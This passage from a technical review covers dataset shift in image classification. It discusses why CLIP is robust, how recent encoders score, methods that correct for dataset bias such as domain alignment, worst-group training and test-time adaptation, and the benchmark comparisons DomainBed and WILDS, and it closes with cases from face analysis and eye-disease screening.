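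The experiment is well designed because it changes one thing at a time, but models trained on so few images are far less accurate than CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question, but agreed that any comparison has to control for the pre-training dataset. Fang and colleagues point out that text also helps indirectly, by making large and varied training sets easy to assemble, because nobody has to label the images.

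In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining data sources makes models more robust. They trained CLIP models on six public collections, including YFCC, LAION and WIT, both separately and in mixtures, and measured robustness on several shifted test sets. No single source was best on every shift, and mixing sources didn't combine their advantages. A model trained on a mixture was generally less robust than one trained on the best source in that mixture.

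This conflicts with the simple advice to make training data more diverse. A mixture contains more kinds of image than any of its parts, but it devotes a smaller share of training to the kind that helps on a given target. Similarly, Liu and He's model trained on a mixture of six collections did worse than the native model on every collection. Developers may do better with the single most suitable source if they have one known target, but may still prefer the mixture if they expect many different ones.

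Another explanation is that CLIP's training data includes images like those in the shifted test sets. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image. They then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that and retrained CLIP on the rest, so the pruned LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. Accuracy fell on some of the shifted test sets but remained high overall, so very similar images can't be the main explanation.

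A second study from the same group seems to have found the opposite. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues divided LAION images by style and trained CLIP models on a subset with only natural photographs. These models did much worse on drawings, paintings and other renditions. The researchers concluded that much of CLIP's success on such test sets comes from training on images in the same styles, and that web-scale data creates the illusion that the model generalises to new styles.

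The two results are compatible because the studies removed different images. If a test image is a pencil sketch of a terrier, the first study removes sketches that look very much like it but leaves sketches of other dogs, cats and chairs, from which a model can learn how pencil lines relate to real objects. The second study removes all sketches. CLIP apparently needs examples of the test image's style, but not near copies of the image itself.

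This explains the large gains on ImageNet-R better than it explains the smaller ones on ImageNetV2. The images in ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are nearly all ordinary photographs, so the relevant differences are in viewpoint, clutter, home surroundings and how readily people recognise the object, rather than style. Neither study removed training images based on those properties.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) looked at individual concepts in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often thousands of concepts appear in five pre-training datasets, then compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

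accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(number of training examples)

If each tenfold increase in examples of a concept raises accuracy by 10 points, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take another 90,000 examples. The trend persisted after controlling for similar images in the training and test data, and in tests on synthetic images.

Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, as a particular model of aircraft is harder than a dog, so some of the slope could come from difficulty rather than frequency. Even so, the result suggests that a larger web crawl is unlikely to fix failures on rare objects, because it would mostly add examples of what is already common.

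However, concept frequency can't explain the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, since both test sets have the same 1,000 classes in equal proportions. CLIP, for example, has trained on the same number of goldfish images whichever set it is tested on. Concept frequency seems to determine how well a model recognises a concept, while the range of views and styles in the training data affects how much that accuracy varies between datasets.

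### Scores of recent encoders

Image encoders from 2025 score far higher than the models for which researchers built these tests. Perception Encoder (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) are successors to CLIP that trained on billions of image–text pairs. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) learned from more than a billion images without text or labels, so it needs a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels before it can name anything. These are approximate scores for the largest version of each:

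| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| DINOv3 with a linear classifier | 88% | 81% | 79% |

ResNet-152 scored 29% on ObjectNet in 2019, and accuracy has since risen to 88%. That is fairly close to the 95% that people reached, although the human test used different rules.

The two zero-shot models score higher on ObjectNet's household photographs than on ImageNet, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The usual ObjectNet test has 113 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, including many similar breeds of dog. A fair estimate of the remaining drop would have to compare ObjectNet with only the matching ImageNet classes, as Taori and colleagues did.

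The comparison is easier on ImageNetV2 because the classes are identical. The two image–text models lose about 5 points and DINOv3 about 7. The 2019 formula predicts 74% for the image–text models and 77% for DINOv3, so they score about 6 and 4 points above the line. But all three have higher ImageNet accuracy than any model used to fit the formula, and a straight line on ordinary axes becomes unreliable in that range. On the probit scale, the image–text models lose about 0.2, less than the 0.31 to 0.36 of the older networks, while DINOv3 loses about 0.3. Most of DINOv3's smaller drop in percentage points therefore comes from being a better classifier overall.

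That contrast fits the idea of home advantage, since only DINOv3's classifier was trained on ImageNet labels for this test. The training images or the text could also explain it, and the three models differ in too many ways to tell from the scores alone.

General multimodal models are harder to compare because they answer in words, which must then be matched to classes. GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on ImageNet's original labels, well below these specialised encoders. Calculating its effective robustness would require ImageNetV2 scores obtained with the same prompt and matching rule. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, the matching rule alone changed accuracy by up to 10 points, more than any of the advantages discussed here.

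### Is anything still out of distribution?

The cross-dataset drop is harder to measure for a model trained on a web-scale collection than for one trained on ImageNet, whose contents anyone can check. A web-scale collection is so broad that most test sets resemble some part of it, which makes it unclear which ones count as a different dataset. Many companies also don't publish their collections, so outsiders can't measure a model's accuracy on held-out images from the same source, which is the baseline for calculating the drop.

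The test images may also be in the training data. ImageNetV2's photographs came from Flickr and were public for years before CLIP, and ObjectNet has been available online since 2019. OpenAI checked for this overlap in its 2021 CLIP paper (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Across 35 test datasets, the median share of overlapping images was 2.2%, and removing them rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

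Exact copies of test images in the training data can also raise a score only so far. If a share *c* of the test images is in a model's training data, and the model would get a share *A* of the test images right without having seen any of them, the copies can raise its score by at most about *c*(1 − *A*). Suppose zero-shot CLIP would have scored 53.9% on ImageNetV2 without contamination, as the 2019 line predicts. To reach 60.9% through contamination alone, it would need to have seen about 15% of the images and to get all of those right, with no similar benefit on ImageNet itself. That is unlikely, given how little overlap OpenAI found.

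The share *c* is unknown for newer models whose developers have not disclosed the training data. The bound also covers only the copies, not other photographs of the same object or test images that developers used to choose between versions of a model. Either can raise a score even if no test image appears in the training set.

"Out of distribution" can still be a precise term if it refers to a specific difference between the training and test images rather than to a dataset's name. The style experiment did this by removing renditions from the training data and then testing on renditions. Similar experiments could remove photographs taken from above, or photographs of kitchens outside Europe and North America, but they require access to the training images and enough computing power to retrain the model.

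Testers can evaluate a closed model on photographs taken after its training data was collected. This ensures that the test photographs are not copies of training images, but a new photograph of an ordinary mug on an ordinary table is still a familiar kind of image. Testers still have to decide which differences between images matter for the intended use and photograph enough examples of each to measure accuracy separately.

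## Correcting for dataset bias

Nobody can tell from one labelled source dataset how a target will differ from it. Every correction method therefore needs something more, such as a second dataset or some images from the target. In fair comparisons, few methods have clearly beaten ordinary training on the same images, and each can repair only some kinds of shift:

| What the developer has | Methods | Shift they can repair |
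|---|---|---|
| Several labelled sources | Shared weights, pooling | Covariate shift within the range of the sources; concept shift, if she reconciles the labels |
| Unlabelled target images | Importance weighting, feature alignment, self-labelling | Covariate shift |
| Labels for the suspected shortcut | Reweighting, worst-group training, last-layer retraining | A change in how often the shortcut goes with the label |
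| Only the images that arrive in use | Test-time adaptation | Changes in style or image quality; sometimes label shift |
| A broadly pretrained model | Careful fine-tuning | None directly, but it protects robustness the model already has |

### Shared weights and a correction for each dataset

The simplest way to use several datasets is to pool their images and train one classifier. In 2012, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*. They treated each dataset as a biased sample of the same visual world, and gave dataset *i* a linear classifier with weights *w* + Δ*ᵢ*. The weights *w* are common to all the datasets, and Δ*ᵢ* is a correction for the habits of one of them. If *x* is an image's list of features and *y* is +1 or −1, training minimises

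½‖*w*‖² + (λ/2) Σ‖Δ*ᵢ*‖² + *C*₁ Σ ℓ(*y* *w*·*x*) + *C*₂ Σ ℓ(*y* (*w* + Δ*ᵢ*)·*x*)

where ℓ(*m*) = max(0, 1 − *m*) is zero for an image that lies on the right side of the boundary by a clear margin. The third term penalises the shared weights for errors on every dataset. The fourth penalises each corrected classifier for errors on its own dataset only. A very large λ forces the corrections to zero, which gives the ordinary pooled classifier, and a λ of zero leaves them unrestricted.

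If Caltech-101 shows its cars from the side, the correction for that dataset can encode the preference for side views. Once the corrected classifier labels those cars correctly, they no longer contribute to the fourth term and have less influence on the shared weights *w*. For an unfamiliar dataset, the developer uses *w* alone.

Khosla and colleagues trained on three of PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09 and tested on the fourth, for five kinds of object. The shared weights beat the pooled classifier by 2.8% on average in classification, but by only 0.7% in detection. Even when they trained on all four datasets, the shared weights had a mean AP of 70.9 for classifying cars, compared with 69.9 for pooling and 74.3 for the four native models. The corrections did capture the datasets' biases, however. In seven of eight tests, a dataset's correction was the best at identifying that dataset's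 images of cars or people, although it wasn't trained to do so.

Tommasi and colleagues found that the method usually beat pooling when both used hand-designed features, but usually lost to it when both used DeCAF features, which come from a neural network. They suggest that more detailed features make the datasets look more different, which leaves less for the shared weights to capture. Both methods still did worse than training on images from the target dataset.

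### Reconciling labels before pooling

Pooling datasets can fail because they follow different labelling rules. *MSeg* (Lambert, Liu et al., 2021) combined seven datasets for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Merging only the classes with synonymous names left 316 classes, and models trained on this mixture were inaccurate and generalised badly.

Lambert and colleagues reduced the 316 classes to 194. They merged classes whose names meant the same thing, such as "on rails" in one dataset and "train" in another. When one dataset had a broad class and another a narrower one, such as "glass" and "wine glass", they preferred to split the broad class by asking crowd workers to relabel each object. If the split would have required new outlines, they merged the classes and lost the finer distinction. For example, one dataset had a single class for vegetation, while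 another had separate classes for trees, palms and flowers.

Models trained on the relabelled mixture were substantially more robust on unfamiliar datasets than models trained on one dataset or on the naive mixture. One ranked first on WildDash, a test of difficult driving scenes, without training on any WildDash images. The relabelling corrected concept shift, because it changed which answers counted as correct and left the images unchanged.

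A different loss function can sometimes do the same job without relabelling. Datasets for estimating depth from a single photograph record distances in different and often unknown units. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019), which introduced the MiDaS models, uses a loss that ignores differences in the range and scale of depth. In a simple version, one would choose the scale *s* and offset *t* that best fit the predictions *p* to the recorded depths *d* in each image, and count only the error that remains:

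min over *s*, *t* of Σ (*s* · *p* + *t* − *d*)²

When a model learns relative depth, depths of 1, 2 and 4 in one dataset are equivalent to depths of 10, 20 and 40 in another. Mixing datasets in this way greatly improved accuracy on datasets outside the training mixture. However, such a model can't give a distance in metres without further calibration.

### When another hospital makes the model worse

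Pooling datasets can create a shortcut even when their labels match. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained some networks on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset and others on the same images plus those from a second. They tested both versions on images from both hospitals. This test favours adding data because it includes the second hospital.

The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among ill and healthy patients at each of two hospitals. Across four datasets and nine diagnostic labels, it fell in 47 of 108 comparisons, or about 43%. When they kept the total number of training images the same, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

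A model can use the hospital as a shortcut here too, because disease rates differ. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. Compton and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on patients for whom a guess based on the hospital alone would be right with accuracy on those for whom it would be wrong. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the first group and fell for the second.

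Some of the harm may arise more simply, because adding a hospital with few disease cases makes a network less likely to predict disease at any hospital. This lowers accuracy on ill patients even if the network ranks patients as well as before. Consistent with this explanation, worst-group accuracy fell more often when the added dataset had a lower disease rate. But a general drop in disease predictions would be less likely to produce the pattern in the 37 cases, so the shortcut probably accounts for much of the harm.

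The effect also depended on the disease. Adding data almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is harder to see. A shortcut improves a network's accuracy during training more when the real signs of disease are faint.

### Aligning the features of source and target

With unlabelled target images, a developer can estimate importance weights, or she can try to make the two datasets look alike to the network. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the best-known way of doing the latter in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). One training step works as follows:

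1. A feature extractor turns a batch of labelled source images and unlabelled target images into features.
2. A label predictor classifies the source images. Its errors adjust both the predictor and the extractor, as in ordinary training.
3. A domain classifier guesses which dataset each image came from, and its errors adjust it to guess better.
4. Before the domain classifier's adjustment reaches the extractor, a gradient reversal layer multiplies it by a negative number, −μ. The extractor therefore changes in the direction that makes the datasets harder to tell apart.

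If *L*ᵧ is the loss for classes and *L*_d the loss for datasets, training adjusts the extractor to minimise *L*ᵧ − μ*L*_d and the domain classifier to minimise *L*_d. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) explains that the aim is features that reveal the class but not the dataset. The reversal layer has no effect when the network makes a prediction, and the developer can discard the domain classifier after training.

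In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, this reduces the source error and the divergence but can raise the third term, the error of the best classifier for both datasets. The satellite photographs had a similar problem, as images with similar features ended up with different labels.

Different class proportions make this failure unavoidable. Suppose half the source animals are cats, compared with 90% at the shelter. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both places, the model must predict "cat" for the same share of animals, *q*, in both. Its error is at least |*q* − 0.5| on the source and at least |0.9 − *q*| at the shelter, so the two errors add up to at least 40%. If the source error is 5%, the shelter error is at least 35%. An unaligned model that misclassifies 5% of cats and 5% of dogs would have an error of 5% in both places. Alignment can therefore greatly increase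 error under label shift, even when the photographs need no correction.

Alignment can also fail when the proportions are equal. The domain classifier has as much trouble telling source from target when target dogs are matched with source cats, and target cats with source dogs, as when the classes are matched correctly. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, describes the general weakness that a single domain classifier aligns whole distributions and ignores the separate clusters within them. Aligning each class separately would avoid this, but without target labels, the developer has to guess each target image's class.

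Self-labelling uses a classifier's own guesses as labels for new training images. Tommasi and colleagues trained a classifier on images from the Bing search engine, applied it to unlabelled images from Caltech-256 or SUN, and added to the training set the two new images in each class that it had labelled most confidently. They repeated this ten times. Accuracy improved consistently, especially when there were few Bing images. A wrong guess can reinforce itself in later rounds, but this was much less of a problem with DeCAF features than with older image features. More elaborate methods, which selected or grouped the Bing images, did no better than training on all of them, even when the researchers used target labels to choose the better group.

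### Using labels for the shortcut

If the developer knows which cue is misleading, she can label it and divide her training images into groups, such as cows on grass, cows elsewhere, other animals on grass and other animals elsewhere. She can then give every group equal weight, or minimise the error of whichever group does worst:

min over models of max over groups *g* of *R_g*

where *R_g* is the average loss in group *g*. In the earlier pet example, ordinary training on the source chose rule A. Worst-group training chooses rule B, because its lowest accuracy on either kind of view is 85%, compared with 60% for rule A. Unlike importance weighting, worst-group training doesn't require any knowledge of how common each view is in the target. But it too can lose its effect on a network that gets every training image right, so the developer has to limit the network or stop training early.

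Compton and colleagues tried a form of reweighting on their pooled X-rays. They discarded images until the two hospitals had the same disease rate, so that the hospital no longer predicted the disease. This often helped, but in some cases the balanced model did worse than models trained on one or both of the full datasets. Balancing also throws away data, which is a problem when one group is small.

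Retraining only the last layer takes less computation than retraining the whole network. The developer keeps the network's features and trains a new final classifier on a small set of images in which the cue and the label are unrelated. This can work only if the features still describe the object. ResNet-152 reached only 50% accuracy on ObjectNet even after its last layer was retrained on half of that dataset, which suggests that a new last layer can't make up for everything the features lack.

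None of these methods can protect against a shortcut that nobody has labelled. They also need examples of every group. If every cow in the training set is on grass, there are no other cow images to weight more heavily.

### Adapting while the model is in use

Test-time adaptation uses only the unlabelled images that the model meets after release. In the comparison of such methods for CLIP by Huang and colleagues, one of them, TPT, makes many altered copies of each test image, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the text prompt to make the average prediction more decisive. It then resets the prompt for the next image. TPS adjusts a short list of numbers for each class instead of the prompt. ZERO changes nothing in the model and just lets the confident copies vote. These are their accuracies in per cent:

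| Test set | CLIP | ZERO | TPT | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 58.4 |

TPS had the highest average on the last four test sets, 63.0% compared with 57.2% for unadapted CLIP. (The paper's text gives 64.5%, but that average includes ImageNet itself.) Almost half of the gain comes from ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. On ImageNetV2, TPS gained 3.2 points, slightly less than on ImageNet, so it didn't narrow the accuracy gap between the two datasets.

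ZERO did better than TPT on average without adjusting anything, so much of the benefit seems to come from using several versions of the image. Increasing the number of versions raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Raising TPT's adjustment steps from one to twenty added about 4 points and took 15 times as long.

Other methods worked better on other shifts. For images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the most accurate methods adjusted the layers that rescale the network's internal values. One such method raised average accuracy from 25.5% to 35.0%, but gained less than a percentage point on the four shifted test sets in the table. Under label shift, where images of the same class tended to arrive together, most methods were about as accurate as unadapted CLIP or less accurate. Two methods designed for such streams did better because they estimated which classes were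 currently common.

Keeping every adjustment from one image to the next is risky. Without resets, TPT's accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because early mistakes led to later ones. The results also depended heavily on the size of each adjustment, with the best and worst settings differing by 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS. These differences are about as large as the gains, and a developer with no labelled target images cannot reliably find the best setting.

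### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

A broadly pretrained model may already do well on the target, and ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow source can undo this. Prompt tuning on ImageNet, for example, raised CLIP's accuracy but moved it closer to the line for standard models. One response is to average the weights before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α lies between 0 and 1. The aim is to gain most of the accuracy on the source while keeping the pretrained model's performance on other datasets. For a linear classifier, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. This is not guaranteed for a deep network, where averaging the weights makes sense only if fine-tuning has not moved them too far. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) pursues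 the same goal by choosing which parameters to update.

Neither method corrects a particular shift. If the pretrained model also fails on household photographs from Burkina Faso, it has no accuracy on them to preserve. The best α depends on the target, so choosing it poses the same problem as choosing a setting for test-time adaptation.

### Ordinary training as a baseline

Papers on these methods usually report gains, but they use different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared 13 specialised methods with ordinary training on pooled sources (empirical risk minimisation). Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven collections, each divided into domains such as camera sites, styles or original datasets. One of them, VLCS, combines PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09. In each test, the researchers chose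 one domain as the target and trained on the others, using no target images in training.

They trained 58,000 models, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each method and target. They then chose among the 20 in three ways. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | CORAL | Adversarial alignment | Worst-group training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
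| Held-out images from the sources | 66.6 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Leaving out one source at a time | 63.2 | 65.0 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| Held-out images from the target | 68.7 | 69.2 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 66.9 |

CORAL, the best method on average, makes the mean and covariance of the features similar across sources. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is best for every source. Worst-group training here used whole sources as groups, so the result doesn't show how well it works when labelled shortcuts define the groups.

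Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in the second row of their table, where it leads by 1.8 points, but they report that no improvement was statistically significant. Switching from an 18-layer network to a 50-layer one raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points, more than any specialised method did. Some earlier papers had used the smaller network, which helps explain why ordinary training could match their results.

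### Why the choice of settings decides the result

The accuracy of ordinary training varied by 5.5 points, from 63.2% to 68.7%, depending on how settings were chosen, while the best specialised method gained 0.9 points in the first row. If a paper tunes its new method on the target but takes its baseline from a paper that did not, the new method can appear several points better for that reason alone.

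Choosing settings with source images can also hide a real advantage, as it did on Colored MNIST, one of the seven collections. It consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. When the researchers used target images to choose settings, IRM reached 67.7% and ordinary training 57.8%. When they used source images, the scores were 52.0% and 51.5%. IRM could apparently learn to rely less on colour, but colour also helped predict the label in the held-out source images, so settings that relied on it scored better there. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the same explanation for models that do well in validation and badly on the target.

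In DomainBed, choosing a method's settings by leaving out one source at a time gave worse results than choosing them with ordinary held-out images. Leaving out a source imitates the move to a new dataset, but each trial trains on one source fewer, and the omitted source may not resemble the real target closely. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because the rule depends on an assumption about how the target resembles the sources.

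DomainBed also has limits. On many such benchmarks, target accuracy rises with source accuracy, so they hardly test whether a method has removed a harmful shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that all of their tasks are reasonable, and ask why a network trained on photographs should be able to recognise cartoons.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work reports improvements, but they tend to shrink when the same team runs both the new method and ordinary training. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports such a comparison for IB-ERM, which limits how much information the features carry. On camera-trap images, IB-ERM's published accuracy was 56.4%, against 46.1% for ordinary training in DomainBed. In the rerun, the scores were 50.3% and 49.0%, which reduced the lead from 10.3 points to 1.3. On another collection, IB-ERM was 1.5 points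 worse than ordinary training. Researchers proposing their own method may tune its rivals less carefully, but here their result for ordinary training was also better than DomainBed's.

*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that an extra step during training improved most existing methods across five benchmarks, though it made IRM considerably worse. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), giving the classifier a description of each image's style usually beat ordinary training on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The gain was marginal with the largest pretrained models, whose best average accuracy of 98.6% left little room for improvement.

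The largest recent comparison covers video, sound and sensor data instead of photographs. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks and described the gains over ordinary training as marginal, though some gains in their tables are larger than that suggests. The best method for each task beat ordinary training by 5.1 points on kitchen videos with sound, 8.3 points on motor faults and only 1.0 point on recognising sentiment. But the method that did best on those kitchen videos came last on motor faults, below ordinary training, so a developer would have needed to know in advance which method to pick to get these gains.

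The 2021 conclusion therefore still broadly holds for photographs. Specialised methods can help on particular shifts, but none has shown a large advantage across many shifts when all methods are tuned under the same rules. A stronger pretrained model is usually the safer choice, and any more elaborate method should be compared against ordinary training.

### Collecting better data

Labelled data from the target dataset can correct any of the shifts, including concept shift, because the labels follow the target's labelling rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

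If the developer doesn't know the target, or expects several, she can collect data from several sources. How the classes are distributed across these sources matters as much as the number of sources. Each class should appear at similar rates across hospitals, cameras, annotators and seasons, as far as possible, to keep the model from using the source as a shortcut for predicting the class.

Controlled capture assigns conditions such as the room and viewpoint at random. ObjectNet is a test set built this way, but the method would suit a training set equally well. It controls only the conditions its designers list, and it produces pictures that people would not normally take. These pictures help stop a model from relying on shortcuts, but they are a poor guide to how common each view is in the world.

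Sampling from a stated population provides that information. The developer defines the population, for example every chest X-ray that a group of hospitals took in a certain year, and draws images from it at random. She can still favour rare cases, as long as she records the sampling rates. If she takes one in 100 ordinary X-rays and one in 10 from children, weights of 100 and 10 restore the original proportions. She knows these importance weights exactly, so she doesn't have to estimate them with a classifier. The method requires a complete list of images to draw from, so it works for a hospital archive but not for the web.

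Collecting and relabelling images takes substantial work and money, but not always a prohibitive amount. ObjectNet's makers discarded nearly half of the photographs they received. Relabelling more than 220,000 objects for MSeg took over 1.34 years of annotators' combined time. GeoDE's photographs cost about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. A developer with one known target may need far fewer photographs. A model trained on 250 GeoDE images, which cost $270, performed better on GeoDE than one trained on all the available Dollar Street images.

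## What the drop means for deployed systems

A benchmark score indicates how accurate a model will be on images that are found, photographed and labeled the way the benchmark's were. A developer whose classifier scores 88% on ImageNet can expect about 88% on more photographs from the same searches, labeled by the same rules. To claim 88% for a phone app, she also needs evidence from outside the benchmark that her users' photographs and their correct labels follow the same distribution.

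When models are tested on a new dataset, their ranking usually carries over more reliably than their accuracy. On ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Rankings can also fail to carry over, however. The tumour detectors' accuracy at a new hospital had no clear relation to their accuracy at familiar ones.

### New hospitals, cameras and countries

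Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets that imitate the changes a system meets in use. Six of them consist of images:

| Task | What changes in the target | Measure | Comparison | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a camera-trap photograph | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find tumour in a patch of tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
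| Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Find heads of wheat in a field | Countries | Detection accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Name the land use in a satellite image | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Estimate wealth from a satellite image | Countries | Correlation with surveys | 0.60 | 0.45 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

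Koh and colleagues obtained the comparison scores in two ways. For the last four tasks, they trained a second model on a mixture of source and target images and tested both models on the target. This is close to a comparison with a native model, and it removes the effect of one dataset being harder than the other. For example, wheat heads are harder for any detector to find in regions where wheat grows more densely. For the first two tasks, they compared one model's scores on source and target images. They consider this fair for the camera traps because they split a large number of cameras at random. The tissue data covers only five hospitals, so part of the 23-point drop could come from a difference in difficulty. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

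The specialised training methods that Koh and colleagues tried mostly did not help. At the new hospital, models trained with three of these methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, lower than a model trained the ordinary way.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops for WILDS and left out several real shifts that did little harm, including a change of location for a system that recognises objects from a car. WILDS therefore shows how far accuracy can fall in deployed systems, but developers can't use it to estimate the average drop or how often large drops occur.

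### Face analysis and the make-up of a test set

High average accuracy can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped as lighter or darker. They also measured the make-up of two existing face benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience.

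| Group | Share of new set | Share of IJB-A | Share of Adience | Microsoft error | IBM error | Face++ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 7.4% | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 44.6% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 41.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Microsoft's overall error on the new set was 6.3%. If its error rate within each group stayed the same, its overall error on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people would be 0.044 × 20.8 + 0.16 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0 = 2.2%. IBM's would fall from 12.1% to 5.1%. Both services' overall error would fall by more than half, even though their error rates on darker-skinned women would not change. Real error rates on IJB-A might be higher, because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits.

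The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the sampling error in Microsoft's result for them is around 5 percentage points either way, far less than the gap between the groups. Photo quality is a more serious alternative explanation, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately analyzed the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent and sharp. In that set, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The set includes only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their zero error rate is imprecise, but the main pattern holds.

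The study can't establish that unbalanced training data caused the errors, because the companies did not disclose their training sets. Buolamwini and Gebru also point out that skin type may go together with face shapes, clothing or hairstyles that were rare in training.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study did not cover, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The first three companies knew about the original test, so some of their improvement could be specific to portraits of this kind. Still, the fall shows that the technology did not make the earlier errors unavoidable.

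### Screening for eye disease

A test set can also leave out images that a system rejects. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied eleven Thai clinics that used Google's software to find diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They observed and interviewed nurses, visiting regularly over eight months according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Before the trial, nurses typically emailed photographs to a specialist and waited a week or two for results.

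Google had trained its model on high-quality scans, and the model rejected images below a set quality. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The model rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article about the work of Beede and colleagues. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

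Accuracy on the accepted images does not account for the images a system rejects. If a system accepts 80% of images and reads 95% of those correctly, it gives a correct reading for only 76% of all images. Rejecting a poor photograph may well be safer than guessing, but a clinic needs to know both the acceptance rate and the accuracy on accepted images to plan its staffing.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme, found much better results for the system's readings. Among 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatens sight. In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred, for reasons that included poor eyesight and unreadable images as well as disease. The two studies are compatible because a system can be accurate on the photographs it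 can read and still be unable to read many others.

A cross-dataset drop can also overwhelm a clinic with referrals. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 30 of whom have glaucoma, and its software flags ill and healthy people at the rates that Rahman and colleagues measured for their glaucoma networks:

| | Source rates | Rates on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 25 | 22 |
| Healthy people flagged | 126 | 475 |
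| Share of flagged people who are ill | 17% | 4% |

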